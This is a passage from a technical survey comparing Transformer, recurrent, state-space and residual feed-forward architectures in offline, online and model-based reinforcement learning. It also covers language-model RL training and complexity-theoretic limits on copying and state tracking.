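Attention over past time steps could add little on these tasks, because a robot's current sensor readings usually contain what it needs to choose an action. Bhargava and colleagues gave their Robomimic policies only one time step. They found that a longer history helped on Atari but not on D4RL. In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, cutting the Decision Transformer's history to one step reduced its score from 267.5 to 73.9 at Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 at Pong. They suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many recorded policies it is imitating. These results are evidence that memory helps, but a recurrent network also has memory.

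### One policy for many games

The Transformer's advantage might appear only when one network has to learn many tasks. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single 200-million-parameter model on 41 Atari games. The training data consisted of 4.1 billion steps recorded from agents at every stage of their own training, from beginner to expert.

The operator does not have to set a target for each game. The model predicts how likely each return is, and the program then favours high returns by sampling according to

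log P(R) + 10 (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

The possible returns run from −20 to 100, so a return 12 points higher gets about 2.7 times as much extra weight. This weighting favours returns that are both high and plausible. It makes a request for a very rare return less likely, but it does not distinguish returns achieved through skill from those due to luck.

The model averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the results, while the recordings averaged 101%. It outperformed every other multi-game method that Lee and colleagues tried, including plain behaviour cloning with the same kind of Transformer, and its scores rose with model size. Policies trained on a single game still performed better.

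The comparison with CQL, which did poorly, is less informative about architecture because CQL used a convolutional network, so both the network and the objective changed. Training was also so demanding that Lee and colleagues did only one run. Later work weakens the case further. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues reported that offline Q-learning also scales across many tasks, and according to Bhargava and colleagues, they also found that CQL does better on weak Atari recordings with dense rewards. According to Omori and colleagues, a Transformer that combines the two approaches, using learned values as well as sequence prediction, consistently beats the original Decision Transformer on D4RL.

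### Recurrent networks on the same recordings

A cleaner test of architecture at scale keeps the objective and the data fixed. Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, did this with 894 million recorded steps from 432 tasks, ranging from Atari games to simulated robot arms. They compared a GPT-2-style Transformer with Mamba and with two versions of xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM. They trained each design at four sizes, from 16 million to 206 million parameters, for the same number of updates. Every model learned to predict actions from the last 50 steps and a target return.

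The recurrent networks had higher average scores than the Transformer at every size. They also predicted actions in unseen recordings more accurately, by a margin that grew with size. At 206 million parameters, xLSTM did best in three of the six groups of tasks, and all the designs performed similarly in the other three. The pattern was the same when Schmied and colleagues removed the returns and rewards and trained the models by plain behaviour cloning, so the result does not depend on return conditioning.

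Removing past actions from the input improved every architecture's scores on continuous control and made a longer history useful. Networks given their own previous actions tended to repeat them, because a robot's movements change smoothly and the last action is usually a good guess at the next. A bad first action could therefore persist.

The test has some limits. Several of the researchers had also developed xLSTM, and the Transformer they tested was an older design without the refinements now common in language models. Mamba had many more parameters than the other models in the main comparison. Inputs were only 150 tokens long, so the results are little evidence of how well the models recall exact details over long histories, which Schmied and colleagues acknowledge is a strength of Transformers. All the tasks were simulated, and every policy learned from recorded data rather than by interacting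 with its environment.

The recurrent networks' speed advantage depended on the length of the history. Schmied and colleagues timed models of equal size on an Atari game with up to 25,600 steps of history, or 76,800 tokens. The Transformer slowed down as its key-value cache grew and eventually ran out of memory, while the recurrent networks took the same time per step throughout. But when controlling a single game, Mamba was slower than the Transformer, probably because its software did not work with a tool that sped up the other two models. Histories can quickly become long in robotics, because drones and industrial arms often need 100 to 1,000 commands per second. At 1,000 per second, a 15-second movement takes 15,000 steps.

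## Controlled comparisons in online reinforcement learning

An online agent collects its own training data, so if its network learns badly, the data it collects is also worse. The first Transformers trained this way often did no better than random play. Later versions match or beat recurrent networks on many tasks that need memory, but some of the strongest results in simulated control come from feed-forward networks without attention.

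### Why online training is hard for Transformers

Many online methods train two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training pushes the actor towards actions the critic rates highly. Both networks learn from experience that shifts as the actor changes. If a robot starts turning left more often, the new data mostly shows what lies to the left, and the critic's estimates for the right can become outdated.

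The critic's targets are unreliable too. In Q-learning, training reduces the squared error

(Q(s, a) − r − γQ′(s′, a′))²

where Q is the critic, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and Q′ is a delayed copy of the critic. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the copy values the next step at 20 when the true value is 10. The target is then 20.8 instead of 10.9, and the critic learns the error. A language model in pretraining doesn't have this problem, because its target is the token that actually came next.

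Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, identified one way in which Transformer critics fail. Their critic treats each number in the state and the action as a token. In one test, enlarging it reduced the average success rate from 46% to 6%, because attention concentrated on a handful of tokens. They measured this concentration by the entropy of the attention weights Aⱼ:

H = −Σ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

Four equal attention weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. Adding a term that keeps the entropy near a chosen target to the training objective reversed the trend, and the largest critic then did up to 43% better than the smallest. Because Dong and colleagues used recorded data, their results show that a Transformer critic can fail even when the data stay the same.

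### GTrXL and the LSTM

In 2019, agents that needed memory usually had an LSTM. DeepMind had used a Transformer in its StarCraft II agent to relate the units on the map to one another, but not for memory. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) tested whether a Transformer could replace the LSTM. They started from Transformer-XL, which stores vectors from earlier steps so that attention can reach further back, and made two changes to create GTrXL.

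First, Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalization step, adopting the pre-normalization now common in language models. This lets the current observation pass through the stack unchanged. If the layers add almost nothing at the start of training, the policy depends almost entirely on that observation. They suggest that this helps because an agent has to learn simple reactions, such as walking, before it can use memory.

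Second, they replaced each residual addition with a gate. If x is the input to an attention or feed-forward part and y is its output, the gate computes

g(x, y) = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ h

where h combines x and y, and z holds values between 0 and 1. Both come from learned matrices. The formula for z includes a constant that starts training at −2. If its other terms are near zero, z is about 0.12, so the gate initially passes on 88% of x.

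The researchers trained each network for 10 billion steps on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, with the same learning algorithm. A random policy scores 0 and a person scores 100:

| Network | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 9.3 million | 99.3 |
| Transformer-XL | 28.6 million | 5.0 |
| Transformer-XL with moved normalization | 28.6 million | 107.0 |
| GTrXL, half width | 22.4 million | 111.5 |
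| GTrXL | 66.4 million | 117.6 |

Moving the normalization alone made the failing model succeed. Adding gates raised the score further and made training more reliable. On a maze task with 25 training settings, 16% of runs without gates diverged, while no GTrXL or LSTM runs did.

GTrXL's lead over the LSTM was largest on tasks that require memory. In another test, a simulated robot had to discover a hidden sequence of pads and then repeat it. The LSTM still did worse with twice as much training. These results show that a Transformer could beat the LSTM then in use. But that LSTM had less than half as many parameters as the smallest GTrXL, so the results don't show that a Transformer would beat an LSTM of equal size.

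Remembering an event is also different from working out which past action earned a reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), earlier research found that Transformers help with memory but do not correctly assign credit to past actions.

### Small Transformers in continuous control

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025) used much smaller Transformers than the 12-layer GTrXL. Most had a single layer and a history of ten steps. They were trained with the standard algorithms TD3, SAC and PPO. TD3 and SAC reuse stored experience, while PPO learns only from recent experience. The tasks came from MuJoCo, which simulates moving bodies, and ManiSkill3, which simulates robots handling objects. A modified version of MuJoCo that hides positions or velocities was also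 used. The paper reports three runs per agent, although its training settings list four to six random seeds.

The best input format depended on what the agent could observe. In the fully observed tasks, observations alone were enough. When velocities were hidden, a single observation did not show how a body was moving, and the Transformer did best when each token combined an observation with the previous action and reward. Using separate tokens for observations and actions, as the Decision Transformer does, worked less well. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that attention works more easily when each token represents one time step.

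How the stored experience was divided into training sequences also mattered. The Transformer chose its action from the last of ten tokens, one per time step. If every sequence lies within one episode, none ends in the episode's first nine steps, so the agent is never trained to choose actions there. Letting sequences start in the previous episode solved this.

An actor and critic can share one Transformer backbone to save parameters, but when both updated it, the gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. The actor is trained to get high estimated rewards and the critic to estimate them accurately, so their updates can pull the shared parameters in different directions. Feed-forward networks that shared a layer had the same problem, so attention was not the cause. When Kachaev and colleagues blocked the critic's gradients from reaching the Transformer backbone, the shared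 version performed about as well as two separate ones.

With these problems solved, the Transformer was competitive. On ManiSkill3, where each agent trained with SAC and received numerical readings, the success rates were:

| Task | Transformer | Feed-forward network | LSTM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push a T-shaped block | 65% | 59% | 22% |
| Pick up a cube | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Rotate a cube with three fingers | 94% | 85% | 90% |

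Given camera images, the Transformer agent succeeded in 86% of attempts at poking a cube, and a convolutional agent succeeded in 61%. The two were about equal on two easier tasks. The Transformer agent still used a small convolutional network to process the images.

On the fully observed MuJoCo tasks, the Transformer trained with TD3 matched the feed-forward network and the LSTM. With PPO, neither the Transformer nor the feed-forward network learned properly, so the algorithm mattered more than the architecture. When positions or velocities were hidden, the Transformer did better than feed-forward and recurrent agents, and beat GTrXL on most tasks. Some of the recurrent scores came from another paper, so that comparison is less controlled.

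*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports contrary evidence from agents that must handle new tasks with incomplete observations. Their memory was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Replacing it with a Transformer or a state-space model, another kind of recurrent network, lowered performance in every case. Each network had a memory state of the same size, which may put a Transformer at a disadvantage because its memory normally grows with the history.

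### Residual networks without attention

Kachaev and colleagues also enlarged their networks from 51,000 to 5 million parameters without changing the other training settings. The feed-forward networks performed much worse, while the Transformers held up better. This difference may not be due to attention, because Transformers also have residual connections and normalization.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) added these parts to a feed-forward network. SimBa first rescales each sensor reading by its running average and spread. It then applies a stack of blocks with the same form as the feed-forward half of a Transformer layer, widening the vector fourfold inside each one, as the original Transformer does. On three humanoid tasks, SimBa's performance rose as the network grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, while a plain feed-forward network's performance fell. Across 51 control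 tasks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat leading methods, several of which needed much more computation.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained residual feed-forward networks with up to 1,024 layers, while most networks in this field have two to five. The agents had to learn to reach commanded goals without demonstrations. The critic learned by contrastive training, as CLIP does, but it matched state-action pairs with later states from the same episode rather than pictures with captions.

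Deepening the network from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance two- to fivefold on tasks with robot arms, and more than fiftyfold on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall. The deep networks beat the other goal-reaching methods on eight of ten tasks.

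Wang and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with language and vision, which they describe as having converged on similar architectures. SimBa and the 1,024-layer networks have much of the Transformer's structure, but they process a single vector and do not mix information across tokens, so they are not Transformers even under the broad definition. As on D4RL, attention over time may add little in most of these tasks.

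Both papers mainly compare their agents with other feed-forward networks and other algorithms, so neither shows that attention would make the agents worse. Transformers can also do well as critics in control. *ACSAC* (2026) describes a Transformer critic with a causal mask, trained on recordings and then for a million steps online. Agents using it averaged 94% success at handling objects and 91% at navigation, compared with 86% and 75% for a rival method, QC. The methods differ in more than architecture, so the Transformer may not account for all of the improvement.

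### World models: from recurrent networks to Transformers

A world model is a network that predicts what the environment will do next, so that an agent can train on its predictions. The first three generations of Dreamer, a series of such agents, used a GRU to carry information from one step to the next. DreamerV3 compresses each image, predicts 15 steps ahead, and trains a small actor and critic on the predictions.

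Dreamer 4 replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) explains that the older architecture could not fit complex, varied data. The 2-billion-parameter system learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined play. This stage resembles online learning, but the agent never trained in the real game.

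Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do this. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to copy the recordings.

Further tests measured the separate effects of the world model and of reinforcement learning in imagination. Behaviour cloning worked better when it started from the world model's weights than from Gemma 3's, even though Gemma 3 had far more pretraining. Reinforcement learning in imagination then improved results further, with larger gains for harder items. During this stage, Hafner and colleagues kept the Transformer's weights fixed and updated only the actor and critic, the small networks that choose actions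 and estimate values, so that training them could not disrupt the Transformer they shared.

Hafner and colleagues also improved the world model's design step by step. The largest gains in video quality came from changes to the training objective, while changes to attention mainly made the model faster. For example, letting only one layer in four attend across time raised the speed from 9.1 to 18.9 frames per second and slightly improved quality. All these versions were Transformers, so the tests do not show how a recurrent network of the same size would have done.

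Researchers still compare all three kinds of world model. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used Memory Maze, in which an agent has to find objects of a given colour and remember where they are. R2I, the third model, uses a state-space layer. In its simplest form, such a layer updates its state by

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

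Because this rule is linear, a program can compute the states for a whole training sequence in parallel. After 100 million steps of training, the average scores were:

| World model | 9×9 maze | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER (Transformer) | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I (state-space) | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
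| Person | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

The Transformer did worst of the three models in the smallest maze and best in the largest, where its lead over R2I was small. Burchi and colleagues suggest that attention has no built-in preference for recent observations, so the model has to learn what to look up at each step. The models also differ in other ways. For example, TWISTER adds a contrastive training objective.

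Burchi and colleagues then let each agent keep updating its weights during an episode, so that it stored memories in them as well as in its context. In a simplified, two-dimensional version of the largest maze, this raised TWISTER's score from 72 to 240 and R2I's from 172 to 244. The change in training removed nearly all of the difference in score between the two architectures.

Training on many games at once can also change how well a Transformer scales. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) trained world models on about two hours of recorded play from each of 26 Atari games. Larger models made worse predictions in some games when each game had its own model. But when one model learned all 26 games, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved predictions in every game.

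### Learning within the context window

Some agents improve at a new task without changing their weights, by using a record of their earlier attempts that stays in the model's input. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces this approach back to recurrent networks such as RL², so it did not begin with the Transformer.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) presents a simple way to train such an agent. Researchers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and record all its attempts, from first to last. A causal Transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it. Later actions in these recordings are usually better than earlier ones, so to predict them accurately, the model must continue the improvement. On new tasks, the Transformer improved with experience and needed less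 of it than the algorithm it had learned from.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, AdA, instead learned by reinforcement learning across a large range of tasks. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), agents that had up to six trials per task in training stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept adapting for much longer. A longer memory alone did not help. To extend the memory with little extra computation, the researchers used a GRU to compress the history before passing it to a Transformer-XL, so this version of AdA combined recurrence with attention.

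There are proofs that Transformers can carry out reinforcement-learning algorithms in context, as in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), but recurrent networks can also learn in context. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the state-space model S5 outperformed an LSTM with the same number of parameters, ran nearly twice as fast, and adapted to simulated control tasks that were not part of its training. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the Transformer in Algorithm Distillation with Mamba to handle long histories with less computation. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) likewise proposes a recurrent memory of limited size.

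### Language models as policies

Reinforcement learning also came to use Transformers through language models. Developers used a pretrained language model, which was already a Transformer, as the policy and rewarded it for good answers, rather than training a policy from random weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in this way. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025) describes R1 as a Transformer with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Simple rules set the reward based on whether the final answer was correct, tested for example by running code, and whether the output had the right format.

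The algorithm, GRPO, does not need a critic. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes the correct answer's tokens more likely and the other answers' tokens less likely. Computing advantages this way avoids the critic's unreliable targets and the conflict over a shared backbone, but the training data still change with the policy.

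Pretraining makes such sparse rewards usable. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. A pretrained model already gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can make it do so more often.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the longer process that DeepSeek used for R1 itself. The team first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they used supervised training on about 800,000 examples, a mixture of the model's own best answers and other material. They finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful, less harmful and better at reasoning.

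R1 shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a pretrained Transformer, but its developers did not compare it with another architecture. A better test would apply the same reinforcement learning to two pretrained models that differ only in architecture. The Allen Institute's work on Olmo Hybrid came closer to this, but because of problems with the hybrid's software, it is still unclear which architecture learns better from rewards.

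## Theory: what attention can and cannot compute

A proof about an architecture holds for any weights, whereas better training settings could overturn many experimental comparisons. Researchers have proved that a network with a fixed-size memory cannot repeat arbitrarily long inputs. They have also shown that a Transformer probably cannot track some kinds of change over arbitrarily long inputs unless it writes out intermediate steps. These limits help explain why language models keep some attention, but they matter little for most robots.

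### Copying needs memory

Suppose a recurrent network with b bits of memory reads a string and then has to repeat it. Its output depends only on its state at the end of the string, so two strings that lead to the same state produce the same output. The memory has at most 2ᵇ possible states, so the network can correctly repeat at most 2ᵇ different strings.

A symbol from an alphabet of 32 carries 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32. A state of 8,192 bits, or 512 numbers of 16 bits each, can hold at most 1,638 such symbols. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that for random strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D, the chance of an error is at least

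1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

At 1,640 symbols, two more than fit, this is already 99.6%. Extra parameters or computing time do not help, because the bound depends only on how much information about its input the network can store. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so it carries fewer bits per symbol than a random string and more of it fits.

Attention avoids the limit by keeping every token's key and value. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies by matching short runs of symbols. It searches the input for the last n symbols it wrote, then writes the symbol that follows them. If the input is "k a r t a m" and the copy so far ends in "t a", the next symbol is "m". Matching on "a" alone would not work, because "a" occurs twice.

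The method can fail only if some run of n symbols occurs twice. For a random string of L symbols drawn from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With D = 32, n = 6 keeps it under 1 in 1,000 for a string of 1,024 symbols, and n = 8 does the same for 32,768 symbols. The network hardly has to grow to handle the longer string, but its key-value cache becomes 32 times as large. According to Jelassi and colleagues, this growth in memory is close to the minimum that any model needs for copying.

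Recurrent layers in real models have far more memory than these examples. Each recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid stores about 553,000 numbers, according to Merrill and colleagues. At 16 bits per number, one layer could in principle hold over 560,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Lack of memory therefore cannot explain why recurrent networks do poorly on much shorter inputs.

Learning seems to be the bigger problem. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, which carry only about 1,400 bits. The Transformer needed about a hundredth as many examples as a Mamba network with a similar number of parameters. A smaller LSTM did not learn the task. After training on strings of at most 50 tokens, the recurrent networks failed on slightly longer ones, while the Transformers' accuracy fell gradually as the strings got longer.

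Language models often need associative recall, which means retrieving what appeared with an item earlier in the text, such as the number next to a name. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book in the prompt and had them look up numbers. Pythia models, which are Transformers, were much more accurate than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text. Arora and colleagues, as cited by Merrill and colleagues, attribute most of the extra loss of linear recurrent networks, compared with Transformers, to recall.

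### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in bits and output a bit. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each layer is roughly one round of parallel work. The gates compute AND, OR or NOT, or check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. TC0 includes some demanding problems, such as multiplying a long list of whole numbers.

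*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that a Transformer without written reasoning can solve only problems in TC0. The proofs assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of bits per value grows at most logarithmically with input length. A small circuit can then reproduce each operation in a layer, and joining the circuits for all the layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. If the number of bits per value is also fixed, no single Transformer can even determine whether most of the input bits are 1 for inputs of every length.

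Tracking five objects as they are shuffled is the standard example of a problem thought to lie outside TC0. Suppose someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, and so on, then asks where one of the cups ended up. Tracking a light switch is easier, because you only need to know whether the number of flips is odd. With cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the first cup to place 3, while the opposite order moves it to place 2.

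Order also matters with three or four cups, but those shuffles break down into a fixed number of counting steps. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this fails. In 1989 Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that following chess moves, written as pairs of squares, is equally hard. If a Transformer without written reasoning could track five cups through a shuffle of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

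Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) still called this a conjecture in November. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted 27-year-old assumption about how long certain puzzles take to solve. The news site Novaknown reports in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) that OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced, and that Anthropic relied on its own AI models to confirm that its formal proof matched the printed one. Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that a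 month later both companies released proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ, which was the expected answer. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that if a slightly stronger version of the conjecture is true, random shuffles are hard too, not just a few contrived sequences.

The theory still allows a single network to handle every input length it will be given in practice, because the limit applies only to arbitrarily long inputs. A program can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. A Transformer that completed one round per layer would therefore need only 20 layers for a million shuffles.

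Trained models fail at much shorter lengths. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two shuffles of five items without visible reasoning, and it succeeded in 3 of 100 trials. It typically answered with the second shuffle. A theorem about unlimited lengths cannot explain a failure on two shuffles, so the cause is more likely what the model learned in training.

### How written reasoning lifts the limit

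A model that writes out its reasoning runs all its layers again for each new token and can attend to what it has already written. It can record the arrangement of the cups after every shuffle, so each step requires only the last arrangement and the next shuffle. The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text, even though the number of layers stays the same.

The amount of writing determines what becomes possible. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, some of which use an idealized attention that averages only the tokens with the highest score:

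| Reasoning tokens for an input of n tokens | What a Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a fixed, finite memory can track, such as shuffles, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

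These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out. The theory has some experimental support. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), small Transformers trained to track five objects without written steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five places.

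When it wrote out its steps, Qwen3.8-27B combined two shuffles correctly in 96 of Lee's 100 trials. Lee also gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents. The median length of Sonnet's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, from 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,661 for 1,000.

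An agent can also leave the tracking to an ordinary program. Four of the models solved none of the five 1,000-swap documents by reasoning alone, but each solved all five when it only had to list the swaps and a program combined them. Most robot policies write no intermediate steps. One exception is τ0-VLA, whose written record of a cooking task lets it track whether it has already added salt.

### Which recurrent layers can track changes

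An LSTM can keep the current arrangement in its state and apply each shuffle as it arrives. Newer recurrent layers use the linear update of a state-space layer, with matrices that may change from step to step:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

What such a layer can track depends on the matrix Aₜ. In S4, an early design of this kind, Aₜ is the same at every step. In Mamba it changes with the token but is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied only by its own factor. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the result of a series of shuffles depends on their order. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that S4 and Mamba, like the Transformer, are confined to TC0. In their experiments, a simple nonlinear recurrent network learned to track shuffles with one layer, while S4, Mamba and the Transformer needed more layers as sequences grew.

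DeltaNet uses a non-diagonal matrix, which *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives as I − βkkᵀ, where k is a key of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose part of the state holds the numbers 3 and 7, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, 5, so their original order is lost. If β can go up to 2, the update can swap them, turning (3, 7) into (7, 3).

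The larger range allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue, so it can reverse a direction instead of only shrinking it. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that, with a fixed number of bits, linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot even track whether a light switch is on or off as it is repeatedly flipped. Olmo Hybrid uses the larger range, but Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not, according to Merrill and colleagues. The recurrent layers in the robot policies built on Qwen3.5 therefore cannot reverse a direction in this way.

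Merrill and colleagues also prove that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In this problem, a program stores a long list of bits and five variables, swaps the variables many times, and then uses one of them to look up a bit in the list. Recurrent layers can track the swaps, and an attention layer can read the list. In small trained models, the hybrid remained accurate as the task grew, while the Transformer and the recurrent network became less accurate.

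A hybrid with one attention layer also has limits. Suppose a text lists each person's manager and each manager's office. Finding the office of Ana's manager takes two steps, because the model must first find who her manager is. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that such a hybrid needs resources at least proportional to √n for two-step lookups among n items. The known lower bound for a single attention layer without recurrence is higher, proportional to n log n.

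The ability to track changes cannot be the whole reason for hybrids' good results, because Meta's hybrids outperformed a Transformer even though their recurrent layers were Mamba, which, like the Transformer, is limited to TC0. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that skill at such formal problems has no obvious connection to scores on a test like MMLU, but they argue theoretically that more expressive models should need less training data even on unrelated tasks.

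### Reinforcement learning inside one layer

Agents that learn in context, without changing their weights, may do so because attention can carry out a learning algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai construct a single attention layer that performs one update of SARSA, a standard method for learning the values of actions.

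SARSA describes each state and action by a list of features, φ, and estimates its value as w · φ, where w is a list of adjustable weights. If a step earns reward r and the next state and action have features φ′, the error in the estimate is

δ = r + γ w · φ′ − w · φ

where γ is the discount factor. After n recorded steps, the algorithm changes the weights to

w + (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ

where α sets the size of the change.

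In the construction, each recorded step becomes a token that contains φ, γφ′ and r, and a final token contains w. Liang and Lai choose the query and key matrices so that the final token's score for each step is exactly δ. The value matrix turns each step into αφ. Attention multiplies the scores by the values and averages the results, and the residual connection adds the average to w. If there is one recorded step with one feature, and φ = φ′ = r = 1, γ = 0.5, α = 0.2 and w = 4, then δ = 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 and the new weight is 3.8. A similar construction updates an actor and a critic together.

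The layer in the proof has no softmax, which cannot give a step a negative weight such as −1. In tests with other forms of attention, a single softmax head did not match the exact algorithm. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends this research to softmax Transformers.

Without the softmax, the attention layer is equivalent to a recurrent layer. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that such a layer of width d needs a state of d² + d numbers, which is 12,210 for the width of 110 used in the SARSA tests. The construction is therefore not evidence that in-context reinforcement learning requires a Transformer.

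Liang and Lai also prove that training can find the right weights, but only under narrow conditions. The training program must supply the correct SARSA update as the target, and the initial weights must be close to a solution. The proof treats training as continuous, with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that features and rewards are bounded and that the training tasks are varied enough to reveal errors in every relevant weight.

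The main tests used random problems with nine states and four actions. On 100 new problems, the trained layer closely followed SARSA and came near the best possible return. The discount factor was 0.5, which reduces a reward ten steps away to about a thousandth of its value, so the tests did not require long-term planning.

Trained agents such as DeepMind's AdA have many layers and choose actions directly, while Liang and Lai's layer outputs new weights that separate code turns into actions. In the actor-critic version, separate code also computes part of the update in advance. When the researchers replaced that part with raw features, the layer no longer reproduced the exact algorithm. The proof shows that attention can carry out reinforcement learning, but it doesn't identify the algorithm a trained agent has learned.

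### What the theory predicts for control

Researchers had applied the Transformer to language, images, games and robot arms by 2022. The copying proofs and much of the work on state tracking came later, so these results cannot have prompted its adoption, but they can help explain why developers keep some attention in their models.

Many controllers have less to look up or track than a language model does. A robot that can see five cups does not need to remember earlier swaps to know where they are. If the cups are hidden, its policy needs memory. A suitable recurrent layer can track them through any number of swaps, but under the usual conjecture, a Transformer without written reasoning cannot. For control, the theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer the Transformer to a recurrent network or a hybrid.

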